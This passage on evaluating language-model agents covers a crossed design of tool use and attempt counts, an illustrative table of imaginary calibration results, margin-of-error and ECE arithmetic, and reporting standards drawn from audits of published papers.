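To learn how one-turn results relate to an agent's results, an evaluator can test the same model in both settings on the same items. In a crossed design, the model attempts each item under every combination of tools off or on and one attempt or several, and it gives its confidence before and after.

The request for the model's confidence before the attempt should go to a separate copy of the model, since making a forecast could affect the attempt. The request should also state which tools, budget and number of attempts the model will have, so that the forecast refers to the right event. When there are several attempts, the system should choose one final answer without help from the grader. Feedback between attempts should be tested as a separate condition.

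Here are imaginary results for one model.

| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, one attempt | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| No tools, three attempts | 45% | 58% | 70% |
| Tools, one attempt | 65% | 60% | 80% |
| Tools, three attempts | 75% | 62% | 90% |

Tools add 25 points to accuracy with one attempt and 30 with three. Two extra attempts add 5 points without tools and 10 with them, perhaps because the model can use tools to check which answer is right. An evaluator who tested tools and retries in separate experiments would miss this interaction.

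The confidence results would be even harder to predict from the one-turn test. Before an attempt, the model is overconfident by 15 points without tools but underconfident by 13 points with tools and three attempts, because it hardly raises its forecast when given the extra help. After an attempt, it is overconfident in all four conditions. The usual one-turn test would measure only the 40% accuracy and the 60% confidence after answering. A developer who subtracted this 20-point gap from the agent's advance forecast would lower it from 62% to 42%, although the agent succeeds 75% of the time.

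The design needs enough items to distinguish such differences from chance. For n independent items with accuracy p, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With 50 items in a confidence bin and 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. A model that stated 80% confidence in that bin could still be perfectly calibrated. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 320 items in the bin. Chance also inflates the expected calibration error (ECE), which counts gaps in either direction as errors. In a bin of 50 items with a true accuracy of 70%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 5 points. Running each of the 50 items ten times doesn't solve the problem, because attempts at the same item tend to have the same result.

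Using the same items in every condition makes comparisons between conditions more precise. Suppose tools raise accuracy from 60% to 70% on 500 items, changing 15% of all answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. The margin of error for the 10-point gain is then about 4 points, compared with about 6 if each condition had used different items, because differences in difficulty between the two sets would have added noise.

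Agent runs would account for most of the cost, so an evaluator on a limited budget could run the no-tools conditions on every item and the tool conditions on a random sample, then compare all four conditions on that sample. The sample needs to be random because selecting easy or searchable items would misstate the effect of tools.

### What to report

Readers can judge a claim only if they know the conditions behind it, and most papers leave some of them out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that tested language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They had the full text of about 4,800, and the table shows how many of those disclosed each detail, counting only papers where it applied.

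| Detail | Papers that disclosed it (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2 |
| Date of the test | 18.4 |
| Tool use | 5.6 |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2 |

Many of the papers that don't mention tools probably didn't use any, but a reader can't be sure. Ko and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in an earlier audit, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite. Of 159 medical papers from leading journals, 96.9% named the model version, but only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. The share of papers reporting every applicable setting has risen slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026.

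The missing details matter more when the conclusions are broad. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. They describe a hypothetical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who read only the abstract could reasonably take this as evidence about every current model. The audit can't show how many real conclusions would change with better models or settings. It also found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions.

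For any evaluation, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the benchmark version, the items used, the grader, the model settings and the date, since a company can change the model behind a name without notice. For agents, they also want the scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment. They ask for token use, time and cost, along with a count of each type of failure, which shows whether an agent lacked an ability or ran out of time.

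A paper that reports calibration results should also give the exact wording of the confidence request, when the model received it, which event the confidence referred to, and whether the number came from the model's text or from token probabilities. Alongside the ECE, readers need the accuracy, the mean confidence, the AUROC and the number of answers in each bin, with margins of error. The score a model would get by stating the average success rate every time is also a useful baseline.

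A claim that includes these details can match what was tested. For o1, an accurate claim would be that, in one attempt with hidden reasoning and no tools, it answered 8% of HLE's questions correctly with a mean stated confidence of 93%, and that the questions were chosen because earlier models had failed them.
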